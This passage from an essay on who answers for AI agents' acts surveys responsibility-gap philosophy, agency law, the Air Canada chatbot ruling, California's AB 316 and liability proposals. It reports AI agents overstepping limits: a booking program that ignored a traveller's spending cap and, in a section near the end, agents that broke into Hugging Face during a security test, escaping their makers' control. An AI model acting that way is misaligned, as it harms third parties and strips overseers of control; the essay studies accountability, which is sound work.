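The first premise has attracted most of the criticism. Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, describes two replies. Santoro and colleagues point out that we already hold people responsible for things they could not control, as in strict liability. Nagenborg and colleagues say that answering for a dangerous product is part of an engineer's profession. Matthias could accept both replies and still say that nobody deserves blame, since a person can be required to pay without having done anything wrong.

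Others reply that people often control the risk even when they cannot control the harm. Sparrow himself says that a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon accepts the risk that it will go wrong. Porter builds a theory on this idea, starting with the example of a drunk driver who hits a child. The driver may have had little control over the car at that moment, but he is responsible because he chose to drink and then to drive.

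In one of Porter's imaginary cases, a care home uses robots to help elderly residents stand up. The robots adapt to each person's preferences, and their makers developed them with physical therapists. A resident called Tom expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside. The combination makes the robot lift him too hard and too fast, wrenching his shoulders and wrists. Nobody foresaw this, and perhaps nobody was negligent.

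Porter traces the injury to everyone who took part in deciding to delegate the lifting to a robot, including the manager who introduced the robots to the home and the people who designed and approved them. She calls them all principals. They are open to moral appraisal for what happened to Tom, but they are not necessarily to blame. They would be if they had been negligent, or if their purpose in using the robots did not justify the risk to residents. Sparing staff heavy lifting might justify that risk if serious injuries were very unlikely.

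The manager can reasonably be asked why he chose the robots and what he knew about their failures, even though he could not have predicted the accident. The drunk driver knew roughly what drunk drivers do, whereas the manager had no reason to think about lawnmowers. Porter does not say that the manager did wrong, and this evidence would not support saying so.

 

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven turn the same idea into a requirement for designers, which they call meaningful human control. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the system must respond to the reasons of the people it serves, and its results must trace back to at least one person who understood enough to answer for them. Suppose a program meant to warn a farmer about wolves has learned from photographs in which wolves stand in snow and huskies do not. It will miss a wolf in a town because it is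 responding to snow, not to the farmer's reason for using it. The booking program failed in a similar way when it lost the traveller's limit.

Johnson argues that no machine can create a responsibility gap by itself. People would first have to decide to release machines that nobody can understand or control, and then decide to accept that nobody answers for them. She worries that talking about the gap as if it were inevitable will make people more comfortable with the second decision. She also thinks that keeping people responsible pressures developers to make their products safe.

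Since Johnson wrote, companies have largely made the first decision by selling agents whose choices their own engineers cannot fully explain. The second decision is mostly up to legislatures and courts.

### Whether a program can be an agent in law

American judges often consult the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of agency law that the American Law Institute published in 2006. It defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees that another will act on her behalf and under her control, and the other consents. A company counts as a person because it can have legal rights and obligations. A comment in the Restatement excludes computer programs from this definition and classes them as instruments of the people who use them, even when they malfunction in ways nobody anticipated.

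Most American states have also adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that uses the term "electronic agent". The term is misleading because the official commentary treats such a program as a tool. Under the Act, two programs can form a contract even if no human reviewed it, but the contract binds the people or companies that use the programs.

Treating programs as tools can leave victims worse off. An employer is generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer chose and supervised them carefully. Someone harmed by a tool usually has to prove that its user was careless or that the product was defective. A company might therefore reduce its liability by replacing a clerk with a program. In 2020 the legal scholar Anat Lior proposed closing this loophole by treating AI systems like employees when assigning liability.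 Her proposal would make the company pay for the harm without requiring the program to account for its actions.

In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Noam Kolt uses agency law and the economics of delegation to identify what can go wrong with AI agents. An AI agent may know things its user does not, have a lot of discretion, and serve someone else's interests. Kolt thinks the usual remedies may work badly. Incentives suit agents who care about pay or punishment. Monitoring and enforcement are difficult when an agent acts faster than anyone can check and for reasons nobody can interpret. He calls for new technical and legal systems to make agents' activities visible and settle who is liable for them.

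Desai and Riedl (2026) also use agency law to find the problems, but they look for solutions in software engineering rather than applying human rules to software. For example, a bank card that rejected any payment over £100 would have protected the traveller whether or not her program was loyal to her, though the rejection would not have shown her why the program tried to spend £140.

Governments have written few rules specifically for AI agents. In *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, Raji and Bashir (2026) found only one formal framework devoted to them, which Singapore released in January 2026.

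### Blaming the chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline came close to arguing that its chatbot should be held accountable for its own statements. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and according to the chatbot on Air Canada's website, a customer could book a flight and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. This was wrong, and another page on the site gave the correct rule. When Air Canada refused the refund, Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

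Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. It rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada had to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts. Moffatt, the passenger, received compensation but little explanation, because Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked.

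Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, reports that New York City's MyCity chatbot told business owners they could take a share of their workers' tips and serve cheese that a rat had nibbled. Nobody at City Hall had programmed it to say this, but the city had chosen to offer legal advice through a chatbot, and could be held accountable for that choice and for how well it had tested the answers.

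Assembly Bill 316, a California statute in force since January 2026, makes the airline's kind of argument harder to use. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant is not automatically liable, and can still dispute that it caused the harm, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or argue that someone else was at fault. Allowing the defendant to argue that the harm was unforeseeable leaves room for the first premise of the gap argument, that people should not answer for what they could not have foreseen.

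### The break-in at Hugging Face

Foreseeability is also central to California's case against OpenAI. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a security test. Farrar reports that the break-in surprised the agents' creators. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the *Los Angeles Times* report *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), the state claims the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

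OpenAI's surprise would not refute this claim. A zookeeper who leaves a cage open can foresee that the tiger may bite someone, even if she can't foresee which visitor. If a court accepts that standard, the state needs to show only that OpenAI should have expected this kind of harm. The court has not yet decided the case.

Three researchers at Harvard, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, propose sorting AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can answer for them. They borrow their categories from medieval English law on dogs and wild animals, as Farrar describes:

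| | Someone can answer for it | Nobody clearly can |
|---|---|---|
| **Low risk** | Pomeranian: a city's advice chatbot | Fox: an open-source model that thousands of people have copied and modified |
| **High risk** | Pit bull: a system that ranks emergency patients | Wolf: a network of agents that earns money and creates more agents |

The owner of a software agent answers for the harm it does, as a dog's owner does for a dog, and the law regulates pit bulls more closely than Pomeranians. Agents without owners are mostly tolerable if they pose little danger. Dangerous agents without owners are the hard case, because a victim may find nobody to sue, although a deposit of the kind that Leibo and colleagues suggest would at least leave some money to claim.

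Farrar gives the Hugging Face break-in as one version of the wolf. The agents escaped their makers' control, but their makers are known and California has sued them, so the agents look more like pit bulls that got off the leash. This also suggests caution about the categories, since a company that loses control of its system should not escape responsibility because the system now counts as a wolf.

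Weinstock adds that one agent may divide a task among thousands of others, making it hard for anyone to reconstruct what happened. This is the problem of many hands again, except that most of the participants are programs.

Legal commentators in late 2026 mostly agree that existing law does not settle these cases. In August, Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, found no clear answer. In October, Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, argued for changing liability law to hold AI companies responsible for what their systems do. In December, Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, still saw important gaps, especially for AI model developers.

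### Who owes the traveller an account

The traveller gave the booking firm her task and her card details, so the firm was handling her affairs and, by Waldron's reasoning, owes her an account. The firm could start by saying that the program lost her spending limit. She could then ask why the firm let a program spend her money without checking the limit again before paying.

Her legal position may be less simple, because ticket sellers often act as agents for the railway. The firm would then have duties both to her, who wants a refund, and to the railway, which wants to keep the fare. Her contract with the firm would still give her some claim to know what it did with her money.

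The firm may not know why the model took "flexible" to mean refundable. If it rents the model from a developer, it can ask whether the model tends to lose instructions during long tasks and whether the developer tested for this. The developer answers to the firm, which answers to the traveller, so a firm that never questions the developer will have little to tell her.

She has a weaker claim against the developer, since she gave it no task and may not know its name. Product liability law generally covers injury and damage to property, so it would rarely help her recover £40. Yet the developer may be the only party that can see the whole problem. If its model drops the price limits set by customers of a hundred firms, each firm may receive only a few complaints. A regulator that could question the developer about all of them would be a more effective forum than any one traveller.

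The traveller may also have to answer to someone. If her employer paid for the trip, he could ask why she let a program buy the ticket and whether she read the confirmation. She is one of the people who chose to delegate, in Porter's sense. But she saw only her request and the result, so it would be unfair to blame her for a fault in the firm's software.

Her position would be different if she had downloaded a free program and run it on her own laptop. No firm would have taken on her task, and the program's developers would probably have disclaimed all responsibility in the licence. In American law the program would be her instrument, so she would probably be bound by the purchase. She could read the log, but she might not be able to require anyone to explain it. If the program had crashed the railway's website by sending too many requests, the railway would want an explanation from her.
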